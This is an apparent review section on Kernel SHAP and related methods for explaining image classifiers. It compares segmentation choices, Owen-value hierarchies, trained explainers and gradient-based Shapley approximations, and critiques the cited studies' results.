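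A much larger experiment used ordinary photographs. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested over 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and scoring formula on 1,000 ImageNet images. With three networks, this took close to a billion model evaluations. They compared a 7 × 7 grid with SLIC started from 49 centres, so the number of regions was similar. Their score is the gap between insertion and deletion, in percentage points:

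| Formula | Grid | SLIC |
|---|---|---|
| Full output minus average output with the region muted | 14.9 | 17.1 |
| Average output with the region visible (RISE) | 15.8 | 18.0 |
| Unweighted linear regression (labelled LIME) | 15.0 | 17.4 |
| Regression with the Shapley kernel (labelled SHAP) | 14.6 | 17.5 |

Switching from the grid to SLIC improved every formula by 2.2 to 2.9 points, while the formulas differed by at most 1.2 points on the same regions. The SHAP formula's score also depended on how the masks were drawn. With 4,000 or 8,000 masks, it scored 24.0 on coin-flip masks but 18.8 on masks taken in order, starting with those that muted or showed very few regions.

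The near-tie between formulas is weak evidence about Kernel SHAP for two reasons. The fill faded out towards the edges of each region, so a muted region kept some of its original content. The SHAP regression also multiplied both the outputs and the mask entries by the kernel but left the constant unscaled. In a least-squares fit this squares the weights, so the coefficients are not estimates of Shapley values. The advantage of SLIC over the grid is more convincing because it appeared with all four formulas.

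Segmentation matters much less when a method doesn't mask any superpixels. *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024) groups gradient maps by superpixel and reports that the choice of segmentation algorithm had minimal effect on the resulting maps. Its superpixels don't change the classifier's input, whereas in Kernel SHAP superpixel outlines become part of every masked image.

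### Regions that follow whole objects

SLIC and Quickshift know nothing about objects. Segment Anything, a large model from Meta, can outline most of the objects in a photograph and often their parts as well. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, used it to draw the regions for LIME. They compared it with four older algorithms on 100 images, adjusting each to give about the same number of regions, 21 on average. Each explanation highlighted up to three regions of an image that EfficientNetB4 had classified:

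| Source of the regions | Prediction changed when the highlighted regions were hidden | Prediction survived with only those regions visible | Average rating by people, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment Anything | 72 | 77 | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 3.25 |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 2.59 |

The large lead when hiding regions is partly expected. Hiding a region that contains the whole object removes all the evidence at once, whereas hiding three superpixels may leave half the object in view. When only the highlighted regions stayed visible, Watershed did slightly better than Segment Anything.

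Segment Anything's lead also depended on the network. On a ConvNeXt network, hiding the highlighted regions changed the prediction for 67 images with Segment Anything and 64 with SLIC. In a test that removed regions one at a time, Segment Anything did worse than SLIC and Watershed with standard LIME but better with three variants of LIME. Repeated runs were about equally stable for all five sources, which fits the idea that stability depends mainly on the number of regions.

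The 87 people who rated the maps for 20 of the images clearly preferred whole objects. Their ratings measure how plausible the maps look, but not how faithfully they reflect what the classifier used.

Segment Anything can also fail to divide an image at all. It returned a photograph of a hermit crab on sand as a single region. Kernel SHAP would then give that region the full output minus the base value, which is correct but doesn't show where the evidence is. SLIC still divided the photograph and led to a usable explanation.

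### Explain Any Concept

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Explain Any Concept*, had already combined Segment Anything with Shapley values. Their method replaces the classifier with a small surrogate model, trained afresh for each image:

1. Segment Anything divides the photograph into regions, which the researchers call concepts.
2. The real classifier runs on a sample of masked images.
3. A small model $h$ learns to turn a mask $b$ into the features that enter the classifier's last layer. The surrogate is $f'(b) = f_{\text{fc}}(h(b))$, where $f_{\text{fc}}$ is the classifier's own last layer, left unchanged. Training adjusts $h$ until the surrogate's probabilities match the real ones.
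4. The method estimates the Shapley values from the surrogate, with 50,000 random samples.

This took about four minutes per ImageNet photograph, whereas the same sampling on the real ResNet-50 took over 24 hours. But the resulting values describe the surrogate rather than ResNet-50 itself. The paper calls the training a simple linear neural network scheme. If $h$ is linear, each class score in the surrogate is a sum of separate region effects, and the regions can interact only through the softmax. Such a surrogate can't reproduce a class score that depends on three regions being visible together.

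The 24-hour figure also doesn't rule out running Kernel SHAP on the same regions. With about 20 regions, a computer that classifies 1,000 images a second could run the real classifier on every mask in about 17 minutes, or on a sample of 1,000 masks in one second.

Sun and colleagues compared their method with LIME and Kernel SHAP on superpixels:

| Test | Explain Any Concept | LIME | Kernel SHAP |
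|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, insertion (higher is better) | 83.4 | 76.6 | 64.5 |
| ImageNet, deletion (lower is better) | 23.8 | 25.3 | 26.6 |
| COCO, insertion | 83.4 | 79.0 | 54.6 |
| COCO, deletion | 16.6 | 17.3 | 20.1 |

Explain Any Concept won every test, but it differs from Kernel SHAP in its regions, its surrogate and its sampling, so the table can't show which difference helped. LIME and Kernel SHAP both used superpixels, yet their insertion scores differed by 12 points on ImageNet and 24 on COCO. In an ablation that paired Segment Anything's regions with an ordinary linear surrogate, insertion was 78.1 on ImageNet and 74.9 on COCO, close to LIME's scores with superpixels. The runs were separate, so this comparison is rough, but it gives no clear sign that the new regions alone raised the scores.

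Before the main comparison, the researchers tuned the superpixel size for LIME, Kernel SHAP and a method that hides one region at a time. Performance, including Kernel SHAP's, depended on the size in both datasets, and values from 40 to 80 worked well. They chose 75 for ImageNet and 58 for COCO, but they give no unit, which makes these settings hard to reuse.

Sun and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer. They trained a network to predict an attacker's chosen class whenever a small trigger pattern appeared in an image, then hid the top three regions of each map. For one type of attack, the success rate fell from 99% to 4% with Explain Any Concept but only to 91% with Kernel SHAP. However, the CIFAR-10 images were only 32 pixels across, so three object-sized regions may cover enough of an image to often include the trigger by chance.

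In a study of understandability with six graduate students, three students chose among eight explanations for each of 200 photographs. At least two of the three chose Explain Any Concept for 137 photographs and Kernel SHAP for eight.

Knab and colleagues later compared Explain Any Concept with their own LIME method, using a ResNet and 50 images. Hiding the highlighted regions changed 38 predictions with Explain Any Concept and 27 with LIME. Explain Any Concept took 327 seconds per image, while LIME took 8. Both methods drew their regions with Segment Anything, so the differences must come from other parts of the methods.

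### When an object is the wrong unit

A network may not divide a photograph into the objects that people see. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (Boubekki, Fadel and Mair, 2024) built regions by grouping pixels that produced similar activations in the classifier. One of its photographs shows a person beside a car, and the networks had learned ten classes that did not include people. With five groups, the person and the car's wheels were in the same region. The person got a separate region only with more groups or when the method included activations from earlier layers.

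Boubekki and colleagues take this as a sign that the person matters little to these classifiers, and they worry that isolating the person in the segmentation could make the explanation misleading. For Kernel SHAP this danger seems small, because a region that never affects the output gets a Shapley value of zero. The more serious risk is a region that combines evidence the network treats separately. Regions based on the network's activations might avoid this, but they require access to its internals, and the grouping can change from run to run.

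A person who knows the subject can also draw the regions. Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021) built *LIMEcraft* for this after finding that automatic superpixels often put different objects in the same region, especially in medical images and in scenes where one object partly covers another. The user outlines an area, such as a skin lesion, or uploads a ready-made outline. The program divides the inside and the outside separately, so no region crosses the outline. The tool runs LIME, but Kernel SHAP accepts regions from any source.

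### A direct test with Kernel SHAP

Brioso, Sichili and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient KernelSHAP Explanations for Patch-based 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, kept Kernel SHAP fixed and changed only the type of region. Their network outlines lymph nodes and the spleen in three-dimensional CT scans rather than classifying images. They explained part of each outline using whole organs, regular blocks, or regular blocks cut along organ boundaries. Each explanation used about nine organs or, typically, several hundred blocks. They filled hidden regions with the density of air.

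The scores below compare muting the least important regions first with muting the most important first. A larger gap is better, and the researchers rescaled it to make different outputs comparable:

| Output explained | Whole organs | Regular blocks | Blocks cut at organ boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's support for the original outline | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Overlap with the original outline | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
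| Spurious additions to the outline | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.67 |

Regular blocks scored best on the original outline, but Brioso and colleagues call the comparison "not entirely fair". The blocks cover more of the scan than the organs do, and some contain the tissue the network has to outline. Muting those blocks destroys the outline immediately, which raises the score but gives a doctor no information about the surrounding anatomy. The same caution applies to every insertion or deletion comparison across segmentations, because each segmentation mutes different shapes in different amounts.

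The blocks cut at organ boundaries did best for spurious additions. In the maps of one scan, parts of a single organ had opposite signs, some encouraging the additions and others preventing them. A map of whole organs can't show this, because it gives each organ only one value.

The extra detail took longer to compute. Explanations based on whole organs needed 1,000 masks and took about an hour each, while those based on either kind of block needed 2,000 masks and took two to two and a half hours. The researchers describe the trends as preliminary because they used only eight scans.

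### Choosing regions for one image

The regions should suit the question being asked. If someone suspects that the classifier relies on a watermark, a collar or an identification code, that area should be its own region, with the rest of the image segmented automatically. On a scanned page, the regions should be the text boxes plus the remaining paper, divided into regions of its own, so that the map covers the whole image.

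When there is no particular suspicion to test, SLIC is a reasonable default for photographs because it did better than a grid in Pihlgren and Främling's tests. It makes sense to produce two maps, one with about 16 regions and one with 50 or more. With 16 regions, exact values take a minute to compute. Both maps need the same fixed fill, because filling each superpixel with its own mean colour changes the base value whenever the boundaries move. If the coarse map credits the dog's head and the fine map credits the grass, muting each area separately will show how much the prediction depends on it.

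The segmentation is best chosen before looking at any map, since an analyst who tries several can end up choosing the one that confirms what they expected. The report should include the number of regions and the range of their sizes. Any total for the object or the background should appear with the number of regions it covers, because the background's share for the same classifier can be 50% or 9%, depending on the segmentation.

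## Which methods need fewer evaluations or avoid fixed regions?

Kernel SHAP spreads its model evaluations over regions that the user fixed in advance. It devotes as many evaluations to a patch of sky that the classifier ignores as to the dog in front of it, and if a superpixel boundary cuts through the dog's face, running more masks won't move the boundary. Some methods avoid this by starting with the whole image and splitting only the parts that affect the output. Others train a second network to predict the Shapley values, or use the classifier's gradients to score single pixels. Most of these methods save evaluations by computing something slightly different from the Shapley values of fixed superpixels, so their maps can disagree with Kernel SHAP's even when neither has errors.

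### Owen values

In 1977 the game theorist Guillermo Owen adapted the Shapley value to players who belong to groups. The Owen value averages only over orders that reveal the members of each group consecutively. If the dog's regions form one group and the background's regions form another, the background is either all visible or all muted when a region of the dog is credited. This rules out most of the masks that Kernel SHAP could draw.

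Groups can contain smaller groups, so the whole arrangement forms a tree with the full image at the top. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, give a recursive formula for trees in which every split makes two parts. (Rashid and Amparore also worked on the earlier study of LIME's sampling.) Let $\Omega_i(Q,T)$ be the credit of pixel $i$ within region $T$ when the regions in $Q$ are visible and everything else outside $T$ is muted. If $T$ splits into $T_1$ and $T_2$, and the pixel lies in $T_1$, then

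$$\Omega_i(Q,T) = \tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1) + \tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1).$$

The formula averages the pixel's credit with the other part muted and with it visible. If $T$ has no further splits, its pixels share its effect equally:

$$\Omega_i(Q,T) = \frac{v(Q\cup T)-v(Q)}{|T|},$$

where $|T|$ is the number of pixels in $T$. The calculation starts with $T$ as the whole image and $Q$ empty.

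Suppose the left half of a photograph shows a dog's face and body, equal in size, and the right half shows a ball on some grass. The classifier gives these probabilities for "dog":

| Visible | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 |
| Right half | 0.2 |
| Left half | 0.7 |
| Everything | 0.9 |
| Face | 0.5 |
| Body | 0.3 |
| Face and right half | 0.8 |
| Body and right half | 0.3 |

The first four rows show how the credit is divided between the halves. The left half raises the output by 0.6 when the right half is muted and by 0.7 when it is visible, so it gets the average, 0.65. The right half raises the output by 0.1 when the left half is muted and by 0.2 when it is visible, so it gets 0.15.

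The last four rows divide the left half's credit between the face and the body. With the right half muted, the face adds 0.4 and the body 0.2, whichever comes first. With the right half visible, the face adds 0.6 and the body 0.1. Averaging the two cases gives the face 0.50 and the body 0.15.

The right half's 0.15 stays undivided, so the map spreads it evenly over the ball and the grass. This calculation took eight model evaluations. Splitting the right half too would take four more, for a total of 12. Exact Shapley values for four separate regions need all 16 masks, including the four that show exactly one region from each half.

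### The cost of a deeper tree

Every split takes two model evaluations, one for each new part. But a region $k$ levels down must be split in $2^k$ different contexts, because each of the $k$ parts that separated from it on the way down can be visible or muted. A balanced tree has $2^k$ regions at that level, which makes $4^k$ splits. Computing a tree with $d$ levels of splits therefore takes

$$2\,(1+4+\dots+4^{d-1}) = \tfrac23\,(4^d-1)$$

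evaluations plus the two end images. (The formula in the appendix to *ShapBPT* has $4^{d-1}$ in place of $4^d$, which doesn't match the paper's own recurrence.)

| Levels of splits | Regions | Evaluations for Owen values | All masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 44 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 172 | 65,536 |
| 6 | 64 | 2,732 | 18 billion billion |
| 8 | 256 | 43,692 | about $10^{77}$ |

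The number of evaluations grows with the square of the number of regions. That is far fewer than running every mask, but still too many when each region is a single pixel. A 256 by 256 image would need 16 levels and 2.9 billion evaluations, which would take about 33 days on a computer that classifies 1,000 images a second.

### How the tree affects the credit

When regions interact only in pairs, Owen values equal Shapley values for every possible tree. Each region in a pair still comes before the other in half of the orders that keep groups together, so the two split their interaction equally.

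The Owen and Shapley values can differ for larger interactions. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 only when all four regions of an image are visible. The Shapley value gives each region a quarter of the credit. The Owen value halves the credit at every split in the tree, so a region $k$ levels down gets $1/2^k$. If the first split separates the background from three pieces of a dog, the background gets half the credit. If the first split divides the regions into two pairs, the background gets a quarter.

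Coarse and fine maps from the same tree always agree, which separate Kernel SHAP runs don't guarantee. In the Owen calculation, a group's credit equals the sum of its parts' credits, so splitting the dog more finely never changes the total for the dog or the background. But the background's share still depends on where it joins the tree, so the choice of tree matters, just as the choice of superpixels did.

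### SHAP's Partition explainer

The SHAP library's Partition explainer builds its tree by cutting rectangles in half along the longer side, so it needs no superpixels. Users set a maximum number of evaluations instead of running the full tree, and the program uses them on the branches that seem to matter most.

After the first split in the dog example, four branches are waiting, each with a weight of one half:

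| Branch to split next | Change in output | Share of the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Left half, with right half visible | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Left half, with right half muted | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Right half, with left half visible | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| Right half, with left half muted | 0.1 | 0.05 |

The program works down this list, so it splits the left half first. If the budget ran out after one more split, the face would get 0.45 and the body 0.20, because they would still share the second branch's 0.30 equally. Two more evaluations correct these values to 0.50 and 0.15.

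Rashid and colleagues describe the rule as splitting the region with the most total credit. But their pseudocode, which they call conceptually equivalent to the Partition explainer, orders the branches by weight alone. If implemented as written, it would expand the tree level by level and waste evaluations on empty background.

Even a well-aimed search can't go very deep. Following a single path down $d$ levels in every context takes $2(2^d-1)$ evaluations, which is 510 for eight levels and 1,022 for nine. On a 224 by 224 image, eight halvings leave a 14 by 14 pixel square. So 1,000 evaluations are enough to isolate one square of that size with full accuracy, but an object that straddles the middle of the image needs several paths. The program can go deeper if it skips some contexts, but it then spreads their credit evenly over larger areas.

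The search can also miss opposite effects that cancel out within a rectangle, because their combined effect doesn't prompt the program to search inside it. Doubling the budget and comparing the maps is a better check than repeating the run, because the procedure is deterministic and would produce the same map.

### Building the tree from colour and shape

ShapBPT keeps the Partition explainer's calculation and replaces its rectangles with a tree that follows the image. It starts from single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest distance,

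$$\text{distance} = (\text{colour range})^2 \times \text{area} \times \sqrt{\text{perimeter}}.$$

The program measures all three quantities on the region that the merge would create. The colour term is the sum of the squared ranges of red, green and blue in that region. Small, uniform areas merge first. The area term keeps the tree roughly balanced by making one large region less likely to keep merging with its neighbours.

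Building the tree for a 224 by 224 image takes 50,175 merges, none of which requires running the classifier. Once the tree is complete, the program starts evaluating the classifier, working from the top down. If the first few splits separate the dog from the lawn, the program can use later splits on the dog's parts.

Rashid and colleagues removed parts of the distance formula and measured how well the map's best-matching area overlapped the labelled object, using 100 photographs and a budget of 100 evaluations. Dropping the colour term reduced the overlap by 24%, compared with only 4% for the perimeter term.

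Merging regions by colour can also produce a tree that doesn't match the objects in the image. A penguin's white belly may merge with the snow behind it before it merges with the penguin's black back, leaving the bird split between two branches until near the top. The method can't use the classifier's outputs to correct the tree, because it uses them only to choose which branches to subdivide.

The main comparison covered seven experiments, each with 274 to 621 images. They tested explanations of a ResNet50 and two vision transformers on ImageNet photographs, an object detector, a network that recognises facial features, a system that finds defects in hazelnuts, and an artificial linear function. ShapBPT, the Partition explainer and LIME each ran with 100, 500 and 1,000 evaluations. Five other methods used the networks' gradients or internal values where possible.

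ShapBPT had better overall scores than the Partition explainer on insertion, deletion and two measures of overlap with labelled objects. Even with 100 evaluations, it beat most of the other methods. Results varied between networks, and on the ResNet50 the Partition explainer did slightly better on insertion and worse on deletion.

The tree's contribution is clearest with the linear function, whose output is the share of the labelled object that is visible. Every pixel of the object therefore has the same Shapley value, and all other pixels have zero. Because there are no interactions, any tree would eventually give the right answer, and trees differ only in how fast they find the outline. Rashid and colleagues raised the evaluation budget from 100 to 2,000 in steps of 100 and found that the Partition explainer needed far more evaluations to match ShapBPT. This is strong evidence that ShapBPT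 localises objects faster, but a linear function can't test how much Owen values differ from Shapley values when regions interact.

In the comparison with ShapBPT, LIME used one superpixel for every five evaluations, so it had 200 superpixels at a budget of 1,000. The studies of segmentation suggest that its maps would have been steadier with fewer, larger regions. The comparison didn't include Kernel SHAP, so the size of ShapBPT's advantage over it is unknown.

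Twenty graduate students also ranked four maps for each of four photographs, without knowing which method had made them:

| Method, 1,000 evaluations where applicable | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| Partition explainer | 6% | 3.24 |

The students clearly preferred ShapBPT to the Partition explainer (p = 0.00008), but their preferences for it over Grad-CAM (p = 0.079) and LIME (p = 0.092) were not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. In later discussions, they said they liked ShapBPT's crisp outlines, so the ranking mostly measures how readable the maps are.

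### h-Shap and isolated signs

Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2021), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, made a much cheaper search called h-Shap for images in which a small sign decides the label, such as an infected cell in a blood smear:

1. Divide the image into four quadrants and run the classifier on all 16 combinations, which gives the quadrants' exact Shapley values.
2. Discard every quadrant whose value is at or below a threshold.
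3. Divide each remaining quadrant into four and repeat, with everything outside that quadrant muted.
4. Stop at a minimum size and give all the surviving squares equal credit.

If the search keeps $k$ squares in an image of $n$ pixels, it takes at most $16k\log_4 n$ evaluations. In an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, it can find one relevant pixel with 160 evaluations, or five with 800.

The method gives exact Shapley values under an assumption from multiple-instance learning, where an image counts as positive if at least one of its parts does. In the simplest case, a classifier outputs 1 whenever at least one infected cell is visible and 0 otherwise, so all the infected cells are interchangeable and the healthy ones have no effect. With five infected cells, each must get a fifth of the credit, which is what step 4 assigns. But each cell has to fit inside one of the final squares, or the search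 may cut it into pieces that the classifier no longer recognises.

The assumption fails for photographs of large objects. Suppose the classifier recognizes a dog only when its head, in one quadrant, and its tail, in another, are both visible. The first round gives each of these quadrants half the credit. The second round examines the head's quadrant with the tail muted, so the output is zero for every combination and the search ends without crediting any smaller region. The Partition explainer would not fail this way, because it also splits the head's quadrant with the tail visible.

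h-Shap also discards regions with negative values, and its equal credits can't show that one surviving region matters more than another. Teneggi and colleagues found that it outperformed other methods in accuracy and speed on a synthetic dataset, medical images and a general vision task, all of them chosen to resemble the search for a sign.

### O-Shap's objection to common trees

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, argue that rectangles and SLIC superpixels make poor trees. They want a tree to have the positive T-property, which means that if the classifier recognises a class in a region, it also recognises that class in every larger region that contains it. With rectangles, the classifier may recognise a dog from a rectangle that shows its face, but fail to recognise it in the larger rectangle around it because of the added clutter.

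O-Shap takes its smallest regions from an edge detector. It then runs the classifier on each region alone, with the rest of the image replaced by fill values, and builds a tree by merging neighbouring regions with similar scores. The tree therefore depends on the classifier and the fill values as well as the photograph, and building it requires model evaluations that ShapBPT doesn't need.

Zhou and colleagues' proof that these trees have the T-property assumes that a merged region's score is the average of its parts' scores. This assumption can fail. For example, a classifier might recognise "unicycle" in each wheel of a bicycle separately, with the same score, so O-Shap would merge the wheels. With both wheels visible, the classifier could switch to "bicycle" and give "unicycle" a very low score. The merged region would then lack a class that both of its parts have.

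Owen values are valid even for a tree without the T-property, because with any tree the credits add up to the correct total and interchangeable regions within a group get equal credit. The T-property is better understood as a preference for trees whose groups are meaningful for the classifier's prediction.

They also argue that pixels in a redundant group would all get Shapley values of zero, because muting one changes nothing while its neighbours remain visible. This is true of one-region occlusion, but Shapley values are also computed from masks in which the neighbours are muted.

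The measurements are mixed. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50, O-Shap compared with two of the other methods as follows:

| Measure | SHAP | h-Shap | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object's outline | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.338 |
| Agreement with the object's bounding box | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.471 |
| F1 score | 0.402 | 0.411 | 0.417 |
| Seconds per image | 3.65 | 0.48 | 2.52 |

O-Shap followed outlines best but came last of the three on bounding boxes, and it took five times as long as h-Shap. The versions with rectangular and SLIC trees appear only in example maps, not in the table of scores, so the scores don't test the claim that O-Shap's trees are better than those two.

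Computing the Owen value for all 50 regions, arranged as two groups of five subgroups with five regions each, takes 9,724 evaluations, one for each mask. Zhou and colleagues estimate 4,096, which is too low for a complete map. A binary tree with 64 regions needs only 2,732, which is a good reason to split regions in two.

### Nested shapes with ordinary Kernel SHAP

*MorphoSHAP* (2026) replaces superpixels with shapes that can lie inside one another, such as an eye within a face, and estimates their values with Kernel SHAP. A pixel stays visible if at least one shape containing it is active. The regions can therefore differ in scale, but the method doesn't reduce the number of evaluations because it uses the standard Kernel SHAP sampling and regression.

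Overlap between shapes changes how to read their values. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 whenever the eye is visible and ignores the rest of the face. Activating the face shape also reveals the eye, so either shape alone produces an output of 1, and each gets half the credit. A reader could wrongly conclude that the classifier uses the whole face. Pixels that belong to no shape are also never muted, so the base value comes from an image that still shows them.

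### Training a network to predict the values

Kernel SHAP solves a new regression for every image. A trained explainer is a network that learns to give the answer directly. For an image $x$ it outputs one value $\phi_i(x)$ per region, and training minimises the average of

$$\Big[v_x(S) - v_x(\varnothing) - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x)\Big]^2$$

over many images and over masks drawn from the Shapley kernel. A final correction spreads any error in the total equally over the regions. For a single image this is Kernel SHAP's own regression, so a network that minimised the loss perfectly would output exact Shapley values.

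Neil Jethani and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021 as FastSHAP. In 2022 Ian Covert, Chanwoo Kim and Su-In Lee adapted it to vision transformers as ViT Shapley, which uses the transformer's square patches as regions. Once trained, such an explainer produces a map in one run, and the correction needs one more run on each of the two end images.

The classifier evaluations happen during training instead. Suppose training uses 10,000 images, 32 masks per image and 100 passes through the data, with new masks each time. That requires 32 million classifier runs, which take about nine hours at 1,000 images a second, not counting the work of training the explainer itself. Kernel SHAP could make 32,000 maps with 1,000 masks each for the same number of runs. An explainer with these settings would be worth training for a hospital that wants a map with every scan, but not for someone auditing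 a few hundred photographs.

Salvage, which Mehdi Naouar and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, trains its explainer to match the classifier's probabilities on masked images. If almost every random mask destroys the prediction, or almost none does, the training data contain few informative contrasts. Salvage therefore uses estimates of the regions' importance to choose a more balanced set of masks for training.

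A trained explainer's values describe the model that produced the masked outputs used in its training. For FastSHAP and ViT Shapley, that model was a surrogate, a version of the classifier trained to handle missing content, which reduces the odd reactions to a fill that Jain and colleagues found. The values describe the original classifier only as far as it agrees with the surrogate on masked images. Running both on the same masks shows how closely they agree.

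The explainer also has a fixed number of outputs, so in practice every image needs the same grid, and it can't handle superpixels that differ between images. Replacing the classifier or the fill means retraining the explainer. Because the explainer uses no masks at explanation time, adding more can't correct a bad explanation. Its errors are likely to be largest on images unlike its training data, which are often the ones people most want explained. Running Kernel SHAP on the same patches for a few dozen images, including some unusual ones, would show how large those errors are.

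### Using gradients to reach single pixels

Sampling Shapley values for single pixels is slow because revealing a 224 by 224 photograph one colour value at a time takes 150,528 steps. MMBS, the gradient method from Schut and colleagues, reveals thousands of values in each step and uses the gradient to divide the change in the output among them. The gradient measures how fast the output would change with each input value, and computing it for all the values together takes a few times as much computation as one ordinary run of the network.

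One sample works as follows:

1. Put all the colour values in a random order and cut the order into, say, eight equal groups.
2. Start from the fill image and reveal the first group.
3. Pick a random point on the straight line between the images before and after this step, and compute the gradient there.
4. Credit each newly revealed value with its gradient times the amount by which it changed.
5. Repeat for the other groups, then average over many random orders.

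The average is the exact Shapley value of each colour value when every group contains just one, and it equals integrated gradients when a single group contains them all. Using eight groups is an intermediate case, so the average only approximates Shapley values, even with unlimited samples.

The credits from a single sample also may not add up to the correct total. Schut and colleagues give the example of a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones. Raising the input from −2 to 1 raises the output by 1. But if the random point is −0.5, the gradient and the credit are both zero. A positive random point gives a credit of 3, and the average over all random points is 1.

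They measured the time for one random order on an Nvidia Titan RTX graphics card:

| Method | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| One colour value at a time | 696 s | 6,064 s |
| MMBS, 8 groups | 0.23 s | 0.28 s |
| MMBS, 64 groups | 1.85 s | 2.24 s |

With eight groups, MMBS was about 3,000 times faster on the ResNet50 and over 20,000 times faster on the transformer, which took larger images. However, a finished map needs many orders. At these speeds, the 1,024 orders that Schut and colleagues used for their main comparison would take about four minutes per map for the ResNet50 and five for the transformer.

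MMBS is slower than Kernel SHAP with superpixels. The 696 seconds covered about 150,000 runs of the ResNet50, so Kernel SHAP with 1,000 masks would take roughly five seconds at the same rate. MMBS saves time only for someone who wants pixel-level values.

The best evidence of MMBS's accuracy comes from Fashion MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. For 40 images, Schut and colleagues compared MMBS maps with reference maps made by revealing one pixel at a time in 10,000 random orders. They divided the squared error by the squared size of the reference map, so an all-zero map would score 1. With eight or more groups and 10,000 orders, the error was close to zero. With one group, which amounts to integrated gradients, the error stayed above 1.1, which is worse than an all-zero map.

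ImageNet networks are too slow for such a reference. Schut and colleagues ran the slow method for only 100 orders on 16 images with the ResNet50 and 30 orders on eight images with the transformer, far too few for its results to settle. They therefore also used MMBS with 128 groups as a reference. Convergence was similar with 16 or more groups on the transformer, but only with 64 or more on the ResNet50. This suggests that eight groups, the setting used for their main results, may be too few for a close approximation on the ResNet50. Using 64 would raise the time per map to about half an hour.

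Schut and colleagues' deletion scores, where lower is better, also show why pixel maps and superpixel maps are hard to compare. On the ResNet50, MMBS scored 0.014 and a random order of pixels scored 0.160. XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients within superpixels, scored 0.158 or 0.166 depending on its fill, about the same as random. This is probably because removing scattered pixels disrupts a network more than removing whole patches, as Wang and Wang's test suggested. They did not include Kernel SHAP, but its maps would probably do badly for the same reason.

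MMBS needs the network's gradients, so it doesn't work on a black-box classifier. The values it assigns to pixels also can't replace a Kernel SHAP map, because the values of a region's pixels don't generally add up to the region's value.
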